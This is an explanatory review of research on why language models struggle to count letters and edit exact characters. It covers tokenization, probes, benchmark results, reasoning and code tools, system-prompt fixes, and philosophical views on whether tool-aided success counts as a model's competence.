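The probe accuracies can't be compared directly with the models' 33%. The probes' data had up to 1,000 words for each count of each letter and included words without the letter. Rare letters also had fewer possible counts, which makes guessing easier. Datta and colleagues kept the test words out of the probes' training data, and argued that this made a control with random labels unnecessary. Keeping the test words out prevents a probe from memorising them, but it could still use clues such as word length.

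These clues strongly affected the results of Acharya and colleagues. On their original counting questions, which did not control for word length, probes were more accurate than predictors based on simple word properties in only 2 of 16 models. After they balanced the questions for length and repeated letters, the probes did so in 14 of 16, by up to 26 percentage points. Most of these models therefore contain information about the count. But the probes were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers, even though the probes had hundreds of labelled examples and the models had three. Most of the contrast between 80% and 33% may come from how Datta and colleagues built their tests.

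The models could also fail without suppressing anything. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes that they represent the count in a form that the output matrix doesn't use. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it answered 49.3% of letter-counting questions correctly, while a probe reached 96.8%. Retraining only the nine rows of the output matrix that score those digits raised accuracy to 98.0%.

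This confirms that the count is readable, but the retrained rows are in effect another linear probe, because they too learned from labelled counting questions. On the related task of counting objects mentioned in a passage, the same repair gave 0% correct answers when the model could write any token. A small amount of extra training for the attention layers worked much better, giving 83.1% correct answers on a mix of counting and addition.

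A fixed preference for one answer could also look like suppression. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The score for 0 is always 0, while the score for 1 is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, even though the score for 1 always reveals the correct answer. Something similar may happen in models that nearly always answer "1" to letter-counting questions.

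### Disabling the component that writes the wrong answer

If a late component overwrites a correct count, disabling it should restore the correct answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested this with lists that repeat a word such as "apple". Each word was one token, so the models did not need to recover letters. For ten words, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have detected the prompt's length.

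The logit lens pointed to a late MLP in each model as the source of the wrong number. Disabling this MLP never corrected an error in the 1B model, which still answered 8 for ten words and changed its answer for twelve from 8 to 16. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average from other prompts. The model then counted nine and eleven words correctly, but its answers for ten and twelve were one too high. This supports the idea that the MLP suppresses the correct count in the larger model, though the recovery was incomplete. Putting commas between the words made the 3B model count ten correctly but didn't help the 1B model.

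The models in these counting studies have at most 14 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between 2 and 9 billion parameters. But when Acharya and colleagues asked for a word's last letter, the probe outperformed the model's answer by 42 points in the smallest models and by only about 1 point in the largest. On their balanced counting questions, the gap did not shrink with model size.

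### Counting characters to break lines

Models can learn to count characters and use the result when their training rewards it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To predict the line breaks in such a text, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit. Given prose with line limits from 15 to 150 characters, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

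Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters on the current line by combining the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads compare this estimate with the length of earlier lines to find how much room is left. Later layers compare the remaining room with the length of the next word the model would write. If the word is too long, the model predicts a line break instead.

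A linear probe could read the line's character count after the second layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the count. Removing the part of the hidden state that represents it made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly changed its other predictions. In another test, the line already had 42 characters and a limit of 50, which left no room for "aluminum". Replacing the activations for 42 with those for other counts changed whether the model predicted a break. These tests are much stronger evidence that the model uses the count than a probe alone, because changing the count changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

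The count is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters in one set of probes. It shows that a model can learn a character-level property of its tokens, in this case their length, and use it within a single forward pass. Because the count depends only on token lengths, it isn't evidence that Claude can count the r's in a word. Line breaks are common in training text, and predicting them correctly improves the model's score in training, but questions about how often a letter occurs are much rarer.

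The team first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of position in the line and line width. They found the right quantities only after using an unsupervised method that searches for recurring patterns in the activations.

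## String editing, and how reasoning, memorised answers and code make up for the gap

Many ordinary jobs, not just puzzles like counting the r's in "strawberry", require a language model to handle exact characters. To hide a card number, a model has to replace the right digits and leave the others unchanged. To read a text map, it has to know which column each symbol is in. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested nine models on ten such tasks, with 1,700 questions in all. They tried to keep the logic simple so that most errors would come from handling the characters.

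### Ordinary tasks that depend on exact characters

In one task, the model reads a log of what someone typed, including backspaces, and returns the final text. For example, "plamt", two backspaces and "net" give "planet". Each backspace deletes one character, so if the tokenizer splits "plamt" into "pl" and "amt", the model has to delete part of a token. In the reverse task, the model writes out a word as it appears after each keystroke: "p", "pl", "pla" and so on.

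Aligning the columns of a table requires the right number of spaces. If the longest entry in a column is "Australia", with nine letters, a row with "UK" needs 9 − 2 = 7 extra spaces before the next column. The model has to know the length of both words and write exactly seven extra spaces, even though tokenizers often merge several spaces into one token.

Other tasks use Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. A shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". In a task based on the board game Gomoku, the model must determine from a grid of letters whether either player has five stones in a row. In another, it must find every difference between two pictures made of keyboard characters.

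Hou and colleagues scored most tasks by exact match, so one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. For some tasks they also report

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits between the two texts) / (length of the longer text).

"Plant" is one edit away from "planet", which has six letters, so its similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

In the table below, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are not. Every row gives the percentage of correct answers except the last, which gives an F1 score out of 100. This score combines the share of real differences that the model found with the share of its reported differences that were real.

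| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a word keystroke by keystroke | 90 | 99 | 86 | 95 |
| Apply backspaces | 0 | 100 | 0 | 94 |
| Encode or decode a cipher | 25 | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| Mask private numbers | 59 | 98 | 54 | 96 |
| Align the columns of a table | 21 | 36 | 41 | 24 |
| Answer questions about a text map | 59 | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| Find five in a row on a diagonal | 34 | 94 | 30 | 81 |
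| Find differences between two pictures | 4 | 98 | 7 | 97 |

String-editing errors also matter outside benchmarks, such as when a model masks identity numbers. The rule for an 18-digit number was to hide all but the first six and last two digits. In one text with five such numbers, GPT-4 found all five but left the last four or five digits of each visible instead of two.

The scores of 0% and 100% for applying backspaces may not measure exact editing. In the example that Hou and colleagues print, following the backspaces literally gives "risinngchixna", but the answer key has "risingchina". This may be an error in that one example, but if many test items have the same fault, a model would have to guess the intended words to score well.

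Aligned tables are the exception to this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 17 points below DeepSeek-V3, and even GPT-5 aligned only 36% of its tables. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4 at putting the right text in the cells, with a content score of 0.66 against 0.95. Part of this loss may come from answers that lacked the required tags, which the scoring program rejects.

The cipher scores look low partly because the texts are long. GPT-5 encoded or decoded 40% of them perfectly, but its average similarity was 0.96. A model that gets each character right 99% of the time would get every character of a 100-character text right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

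Hou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to tokenization, but they did not test the models on the same questions with different tokens. Some of the tasks would be hard anyway. Finding a diagonal line of five stones in Gomoku requires comparing positions in five rows, even if each square is a separate token. Both non-reasoning models scored about a third on diagonals, which is what guessing would give if a board's three possible outcomes were equally common.

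### What reasoning costs

Reasoning closed most of the gap on these tasks, but it took many more tokens. On the typing tasks, GPT-4 used an average of 22 tokens per answer and GPT-5 used 1,011. On Gomoku, GPT-5 used 11,618, or about 52 for each of the 225 squares on the board that Hou and colleagues print.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning. Hou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running OpenAI's o4-mini on the same questions with a high and a low reasoning budget.

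| Task | Score, high budget | Tokens | Score, low budget | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in a row on a diagonal | 97 | 15,259 | 42 | 2,310 |
| Differences between two pictures | 95 | 7,237 | 58 | 2,744 |
| Aligned tables | 59 | 23,276 | 34 | 2,436 |
| Ciphers | 38 | 24,118 | 14 | 3,404 |
| Masking | 88 | 3,563 | 86 | 895 |
| Typing tasks | 97 | 1,997 | 95 | 676 |

With a quarter to a third of the tokens, o4-mini lost only two points on masking and typing, but it lost much more on tasks where it had to keep track of many positions or transform a long text. A single score for "o4-mini with reasoning" would therefore be misleading unless the token budget is reported with it.

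Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Hou and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model had to rewrite short DNA or protein sequences by a fixed rule, after reasoning for an exact number of tokens between 256 and 16,384. If it began to stop early, the researchers inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue, and if it went over the limit, they cut it off. Its similarity score rose, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and then fell clearly. In the longest runs, the model introduced new mistakes.

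This is weak evidence about stronger models, because the small model gave no fully correct answers on the sequence task in the main test, and it was made to continue reasoning rather than choosing to. But the result fits the mixed effects of reasoning in SyntaxBench. An evaluator who wants a model's best score should try several reasoning budgets instead of assuming the largest is best.

### Spelling the word out

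To count the r's in "strawberry" by reasoning, a model might write each letter followed by the number of r's so far:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3.

When a model spells out a word and counts as it goes, each letter has its own token and the text stores the running total. The model still has to recover the spelling from longer tokens, and if it leaves out a letter, it may count correctly from a wrong spelling.

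Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found step-by-step reasoning to be the most reliable remedy. They tested nine models on 500 English words with four kinds of question: how often a letter occurs, whether a word contains a given string, how long the word is, and how many different letters it has. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on the first kind. With reasoning, it scored close to 100% on all four.

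In one example, Llama 3 answered directly that "confusable" has two a's. When asked to reason, it spelled out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and found one.

The baseline on letter counting was weaker than it looks. The letter to be counted appeared at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so the correct answer must have been "one" for at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have nearly matched GPT-4o without reasoning and easily beaten the other eight models. GPT-4o's near-perfect score with reasoning is well above what this shortcut could produce.

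The alternatives were less reliable. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting questions with worked reasoning, which raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4% but lowered its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word from 57.8% to 35.0%. Worked examples in the prompt helped most open models count a letter but made several models worse at other tasks. Changing the prompt's wording had large but inconsistent effects. Across six prompts, GPT-4o's letter-counting score ranged from 82.4% to 93.4%, and Llama 3's from 22.4% to 55.4%.

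Xu and Ma also concluded that tokenization doesn't cause the failures, because giving models separate letters did not improve their scores. Zheng and colleagues later found a gain with the same kind of intervention, and Xu and Ma's test may have missed a similar benefit because the tokens were unfamiliar to the models. The success of reasoning isn't evidence against tokenization as the cause either, since a model that spells out a word is giving itself the separate letters.

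### Finding the spelled-out word in a transcript

A model may spell out the word in its visible answer or in a separate reasoning trace. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* checked both in a letter-counting test of six models, which had no system prompt and no tools. It used a pattern-matching program and a panel of three language models to find every response that broke the word into letters. The models' overall accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with reasoning set to high.

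| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled out in the answer, reasoning off | Spelled out in the trace, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |
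| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With reasoning off, the Claude models nearly always spelled out the word in their visible answers and made no mistakes. The GPT models usually gave a short answer without spelling out the word, and GPT-5.4-mini was wrong two-thirds of the time. Switching off reasoning therefore removed most of the letter-by-letter work from the GPT models but not from the Claude models.

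Models that already spelled out the word more often generally gained less from reasoning, but the relation is looser than the almost perfectly inverse one the researchers describe. With reasoning off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite spelled out the word far more often than GPT-5.4, yet it gained slightly more from reasoning, 26 points against 23. With only six models and five questions, the result is better evidence of where models spell out the word than of how much spelling it out helps.

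To measure counting in a single forward pass, an evaluator also has to restrict the visible answer, as CharBench did, and check that the model obeyed. Reasoning-token counts help with that check. With reasoning off, the median count for the GPT and Gemini models was zero. Anthropic doesn't report a separate count, so the researchers had only the returned text for Claude, and a provider may return a summary instead of the full reasoning trace.

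### Can reasoning recover everything that tokens hide?

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, argue that tokenization sets a basic limit on what step-by-step reasoning can achieve. They define token awareness as

TokenAware(t, p) = 1 if the embedding of token t contains the property p, and 0 otherwise.

For letter counting, p could be the number of r's in "berry". They argue that if token awareness is 0, any reasoning that relies on this property will fail, because every later step starts from a faulty input. They also argue that reasoning can fail if the vocabulary has no good way to write down an intermediate result.

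In the 2024 counting experiment with strings of a's and b's, reasoning helped GPT-4o mini on long strings only when the letters had separators between them.

But the definition is too narrow to establish a general limit. Hiraoka and Inui found that much of a token's spelling becomes readable only in the later layers, so a property can be missing from the embedding and still be available when the model writes its next token. The second argument is weak for letters and digits, because ordinary BPE vocabularies include the single characters, so a model that can work out the next letter can write it as a separate token.

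Zhang and colleagues' string-reversal test also suggests a less rigid limit. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings, either plain or as a list of separate characters, and either left the reasoning steps to the model or specified them in the prompt.

| Length | Plain, own steps | List, own steps | Plain, prescribed steps | List, prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 46.0% | 70.0% | 50.2% | 72.1% |
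| 10–15 | 8.6% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 56.9% |
| 15–20 | 2.5% | 20.1% | 24.9% | 44.4% |
| 25–30 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |

Separating the characters helped at every length. For strings of more than 15 characters, prescribing the steps helped more, even with the original tokens, so GPT-4o mini was capable of more than it achieved with its own steps. When it used its own steps to sort 15 to 20 letters, its accuracy was 0.4% for plain strings and 1.1% for lists, so merged tokens can't have been the main obstacle there.

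The choice of strings probably explains much of the disagreement with Xu and Ma. Their words averaged about nine letters, and models have had some chance to learn the spelling of common words. A token such as "abaa" in a random string helps them much less. GPT-5's scores on text maps and Gomoku boards suggest that stronger models can recover the characters even from unusual text, using thousands of tokens. For those models, the tokenizer seems to add work more than it sets a fixed limit on what they can do.

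### Memorised answers

A model can also be right because it has memorised the answer to a famous question. The transcript would then usually show a short reply, with no spelled-out word and no tool call. A model that counted the letters in one forward pass would leave the same transcript, so the evaluator has to change the question to tell the two apart.

The dual-process researchers did this with "raspberry". They replaced its three r's with w's to make "waspbewwy", and also made "laspbelly" and "baspbebbby". The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 with reasoning off.

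| Model | r in "raspberry" (3) | w in "waspbewwy" (3) | s in "laspbelly" (1) | b in "baspbebbby" (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 0 | 99 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 9 | 5 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 | 9 | 63 | 100 |
| Both Claude models | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Changing the r's in "raspberry" to w's lowered GPT-5.4's score from 95 to 0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 98 to 9. A memorised answer would produce this pattern. With high reasoning, both models got "waspbewwy" right all 100 times.

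Memorisation doesn't explain all the results in the table. GPT-5.4 also did well on the other two invented words, including one with five b's, so it could count letters in some words that it can't have seen in a famous question. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly always wrong about "raspberry". The altered word also has different tokens and a less familiar spelling. When Hou and colleagues trained probes to read a string's letters from Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states, the probes did best on normal words, worse on misspelled words and worst on random letters.

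A drop on altered words therefore shows that the original score depended on the particular word, but not why. To help find the reason, an evaluator could take a few famous questions and write twenty versions of each with invented words, keeping the length and the positions of the repeated letter fixed. A third group could use ordinary words with the same pattern of repeated letters. If a model did well on the ordinary words but badly on the invented ones, unfamiliar spelling would be a better explanation than a memorised answer. If it did badly on both groups but well on the famous words, that would point to memorisation.

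### What happens in a code call

The third workaround is to have a program process the characters. To answer "How many r's are in raspberry?", the model might write the Python expression `"raspberry".count("r")`, which returns 3. The tokenizer is still involved in most of the process.

| Step | Does it pass through the tokenizer? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises that code would help | Yes, the model reads the question as tokens | It answers directly |
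| The model copies the string into the code | Yes, when it reads the string and when it writes it | It changes a character or adds a space |
| The model writes the operation | Yes, it writes the code as tokens | It chooses the wrong operation |
| The interpreter runs the code | No, Python works on characters | The code crashes or runs too long |
| The model reads the result and answers | Yes, the scaffold returns the result as text, which the tokenizer encodes | It misreports or ignores the result |

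A model can be able to write the code a task needs and still fail to recognise that the task needs code. Xu and Ma tested models specialised in programming, such as CodeGemma and DeepSeek Coder V2. The models wrote Python programs that counted correctly, but the researchers had made the decision to use code and ran the programs themselves. When asked the same question in ordinary words, the models answered no better than general models.

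Copying is easier than spelling because the model only has to produce tokens that decode to the same text, which it can do without information about the letters in each token. These tokens may differ from those in the question, since a word often has a different token after a quotation mark than after a space.

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and asked open-weight models to replace those words and leave everything else unchanged. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes produced the original word again but with different tokens. For example, a model could replace the single token for "unbelievable" with "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit because the token IDs change but the word doesn't.

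The researchers sorted the phantom edits into eight types, including moved spaces, added line breaks and words split in new places. In Gemma 3 4B, 72% of the phantom edits replaced one token with another, and the researchers say a major cause is that a word can have separate tokens with and without a leading space. When they blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, the rate fell to between 0% and 5% in all the models. Most models also left fewer words unchanged, so some could evidently have found a replacement before the tokens were blocked.

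Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistake a new token sequence for a new word. The brackets may explain some cases more simply. They change which token is normal for a word, so a model that copied the word without its brackets could also produce a different token. Asking the models to copy the articles without replacing anything would show how often this happens.

Most of these changes are harmless in a code call, because Python receives the same decoded text whether "unbelievable" came from one token or three. Extra spaces and line breaks do matter, because Python counts them as characters. `len("Saturday")` returns 8, but `len(" Saturday")` returns 9. A leading space also shifts every letter's position by one, but doesn't change a count of the a's.

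The code itself can contain a character-level mistake. `"Raspberry".count("r")` returns 2, because Python treats the capital R as a different character. Python also counts positions from 0, so an otherwise correct program can give the wrong answer if positions in the question start at 1.

The model's last step is to copy the program's result into its answer, which is easy when the result is a single number. If the result is a long reversed string or an edited document, the model can make a copying mistake even when the program's output is correct. Some scaffolds avoid this by saving the output directly to a file.

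The chance of a correct answer by this route is the product of the chances at each step:

P(correct) = P(calls the tool) × P(copies correctly) × P(writes the right code) × P(reports the result correctly),

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded and the interpreter works. If each is 99%, the total is about 96%. A model that doesn't call the tool may still answer correctly in another way, so its overall accuracy can be higher.

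Most of these errors are easy to locate from the log of a code call. An evaluator can automatically check whether the string in the code matches the string in the question, whether a reference program gives the same output on the same input, and whether the final answer matches the tool's output. The log shows what the model did and what the tool did, but it doesn't settle whether a success should count as the model's own ability.

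### Fixing the problem in the system prompt

A developer can also change the scaffold so that the model spells words out more often. A simple way is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the text placed before the user's messages. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) quotes Anthropic's instruction to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for counting words, letters or characters. Claude had to think step by step and count explicitly by "assigning a number to each" before it answered. The article calls such instructions hot fixes, or quick repairs for known mistakes.

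The instruction made it normal for the model to use a method it was already capable of, but gave it no new knowledge of spelling. It is hard to say whether the instruction worked, because the article does not compare scores with and without it.

The fix also applied only to some users. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, the prompts published there apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to its API, which developers and most evaluators use. The same Claude model could therefore have counted letters more carefully in the app than in an evaluation. An evaluator who wants to test what app users receive has to include the published prompt and the app's tools.

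Anthropic removed the counting instruction when it released Claude 4 in May 2025. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) reports that the new model still answered the strawberry question correctly, and infers that Anthropic had trained the behaviour into it. One famous question is weak evidence for this. The dual-process check provides better evidence, though for later models. With no system prompt and reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spelled out the words in 87% of its answers and Haiku 4.5 in 100%, including answers about invented words. By then, Claude no longer needed a system prompt instruction to count letter by letter.

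The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 has broader instructions to check work, where needed, by "running the analysis tool or working through test cases manually". Users can turn code execution on or off in the settings. Two people who ask the same Claude model the same question in the same app may therefore be using different systems, because only one of them can run a program while the other has to spell the word out.

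## Deciding whether success with a tool shows the model's competence

A model can correctly report that "strawberry" has three r's by writing a line of Python that counts them. Whether this shows that the model can count letters depends on what "can" means and on whether its tools are considered part of the model. Philosophers and psychologists debated both questions long before chatbots existed, and their arguments lead to three ways of assigning credit for the answer.

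### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person or animal is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, whose poor control of their hands makes them drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall.

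In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the subject, and an anxious student who knows it can fail. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers watch for success without competence in language models but tend to overlook failure despite competence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, prompt format and output limits among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

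A code interpreter might supply answers the model couldn't work out itself, like a cheating student's hidden notes, or it might help the model carry out a method it already understands, like pen and paper for a long sum.

### The strict view: credit only what the model does without tools

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a thing can be connected to a thinker without being part of the thinker. They call the mistake of inferring the second from the first the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they mock it with the claim that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because someone had coupled it to a mathematician. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, but the nerves are not part of the muscles. By the same reasoning, connecting a model to Python doesn't make Python's counting part of the model.

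The strict view also has a practical advantage, because a developer can put the same model into many products with different tools, and the model is the only component they all share. Clark and Chalmers (1998) reject the strict view in *The Extended Mind*, but they describe its appeal as the idea of a "Naked Mind", a package of abilities that a thinker can bring to any task in any surroundings.

It is hard to say what counts as the model without its tools. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that the core of a language model can't answer a typed question without at least a tokenizer and a rule for picking tokens.

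Reasoning is another borderline case, because a model that spells out a word uses its own output as a notepad. Clark and Chalmers remark that even people who insist on portable abilities tend to allow counting on one's fingers. Reasoning is similar, since no outside program does the counting. Under a sensible version of the strict view, evaluators would therefore credit the model with what it does by reasoning, but report that score separately.

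### The system view: credit the whole

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Turning a block on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn a block to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if turning the block in the head counts as thinking, turning it on the screen should too. They add that removing the external part of such a system would lower the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would.

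Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

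Testing Otto without his notebook would reveal little about how he manages in daily life, and testing a model without its interpreter may likewise reveal little about what a user can get from the product. *The Library Theorem* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that a model with an organised external store of information is a different cognitive system, not the same model with a tool. This holds only when the model consults the store, because a model that answers from memory instead is working alone.

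Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind mainly because he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can use it without difficulty, and automatically accepts what he finds there. A code interpreter meets the first condition only in some products and for some questions. The last condition is a poor fit for evaluation. Under it, unquestioning trust strengthens the case for counting the tool as part of the mind, but an evaluator usually wants a model to question a suspicious result.

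The system view also doesn't imply that the model can count letters. Even if Otto and his notebook together know the address, the address isn't stored in Otto's brain. A system can also have fewer abilities than the model inside it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its harmful ability, but the system of model and filter lacks it.

### The conditional view: remove the irrelevant obstacles

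On the conditional view, the evaluator should ask what the model would do if nothing irrelevant to the ability hindered it. Millière and Rathkopf describe several kinds of obstacle: the test may demand an unrelated skill, the model may have too little room to compute, or one process inside the model may interfere with another. A demand excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test.

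They illustrate this with a dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The failure might reflect poor counting rather than poor reasoning by analogy.

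A Python interpreter is a fair aid in that test because the researchers aren't trying to measure counting, but in a letter-counting test it would do the counting that the test is meant to measure. An evaluator therefore has to specify the ability being measured before deciding whether a tool is a fair aid.

Harding and Sharadin offer a more exact definition. In simplified form,

a model can do X if there are some conditions in which, whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X, it reliably succeeds.

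They suggest a behavioural test for whether an output is an attempt. The answer should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If "strawberry" becomes "strawbery", the number of r's in the answer should fall from three to two. If "how many r's are in" becomes "how often does r occur in", the answer shouldn't change. A model that recites a memorised three would fail the first check, so its correct answer for "strawberry" would not count as evidence.

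The test works less well for tools. A model that passes every word to a ready-made letter-counting function would respond to the right changes and ignore the others. If the permitted conditions include that function, almost any model that can fill in a function call would qualify as able to count letters. Harding and Sharadin partly answer this by suggesting that a model with complex scaffolding be treated as a new model. The ability would then belong to the combination of model and tool, which brings the conditional view close to the system view.

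A model doesn't need to count as people do to be competent. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method only because it isn't human, and say that what matters is whether it is general. By this standard, a model that had learned the number of r's in every token and added them up would be competent, but one that had stored the answers for a few famous words would not.

### Is the tokenizer like poor eyesight?

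Firestone describes an experiment that supports the comparison with eyesight. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, although people see no difference. Some researchers took this as evidence that people and machines process images very differently. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. A picture of a cat altered in this way also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly, which showed that part of the apparent difference came from the eye rather than the mind.

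A tokenizer similarly converts text before the model receives it, and giving the model separate letters is a way to correct for this. Llama counted letters somewhat better when Zheng and colleagues did this, so the tokenizer had hidden some of Llama's ability.

Correcting for an obstacle can also give evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language as well as the vocal tract for speech. Llama's remaining errors are weaker evidence of a missing ability, because the separate letters were also an unfamiliar kind of input.

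The comparison with eyesight doesn't hold here. Glasses help at once because the wearer's brain has already learned to use sharp images, but Llama was more like a person born blind who gains sight as an adult and still has to learn to see. The StochasTok experiments suggested that much of the tokenizer's effect is on what the model learns, and that part isn't an outside obstacle.

Harding and Sharadin treat the tokenizer as a condition of the test rather than part of the model, partly because changing it can improve performance. But they consider this largely a convention, and say that any feature that stays fixed in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. It makes sense to treat the tokenizer as part of the product if a company's customers can't change it, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can count letters once it has them should treat the tokenizer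 as an obstacle to remove.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, has a method that can separate the two questions. It measures

P(correct answer | the evaluator sets the prerequisite to state a),

where the model may have to supply the prerequisite itself, receive it correctly or receive it wrongly. For letter counting, the prerequisite is the spelling.

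| Spelling | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | How many r's are in "strawberry"? | Spelling and counting together |
| Supplied correctly | The same question, with s t r a w b e r r y | Counting |
| Supplied wrongly | The same question, with s t r a w b e r y | Whether a bad spelling misleads the model |

When given the wrong spelling, a model that answers "two" is probably counting the letters it received, while one that answers "three" is relying on something else, such as its own knowledge of the word. Boman proposes a similar comparison that also includes an irrelevant text of the same length as a control, which shows whether the spelling itself helps or the model benefits from having more tokens to work with.

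### Running the same questions in six ways

These arguments suggest giving the same questions to the model in four conditions, then to a weaker model, and finally to a program that uses no language model.

| Run | What it adds or removes | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no tools | The model may write only the answer | What it can do in very few forward passes |
| Reasoning, no tools | Room to write out steps | Whether it can do the task unaided with more computation |
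| General code interpreter | A tool that runs any program | Whether it can find and write a method |
| Purpose-built function, such as `count_letter(word, letter)` | A method that someone else wrote | Whether it can recognise the task and fill in the word and the letter |
| Weaker model with the same tools | A less capable model | How much the result depends on the stronger model |
| Fixed script, no model | No language understanding | How many questions need a model at all |

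The script might look for a single letter and a word in quotation marks, then count how often the letter appears in the word. It would fail on "How many times does the first letter of 'rabbit' occur in 'strawberry'?" because the question doesn't state the letter directly.

When a model does badly with the interpreter, testing it with the purpose-built function can help show why. If it succeeds with the function, it understood the question but had trouble choosing or writing the program. If it fails with both, the problem is probably something else, perhaps copying the word.

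Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can hold different models back by different amounts, so evaluators should compare models with each tested in the conditions where it does best. For instance, if the weaker model fails because it formats its function calls wrongly, an example in the prompt might fix this, and testing without one would exaggerate the gap between the models.

### Finding out who did the work

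Two models can reach the same score while doing very different shares of the work themselves. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts still contain information about models' capabilities when a benchmark has become too easy for its scores to separate them. In some domains, the paper found this information in the reasoning and tool calls but not in the models' messages. Evaluators should therefore keep the full log, not just the final answers.

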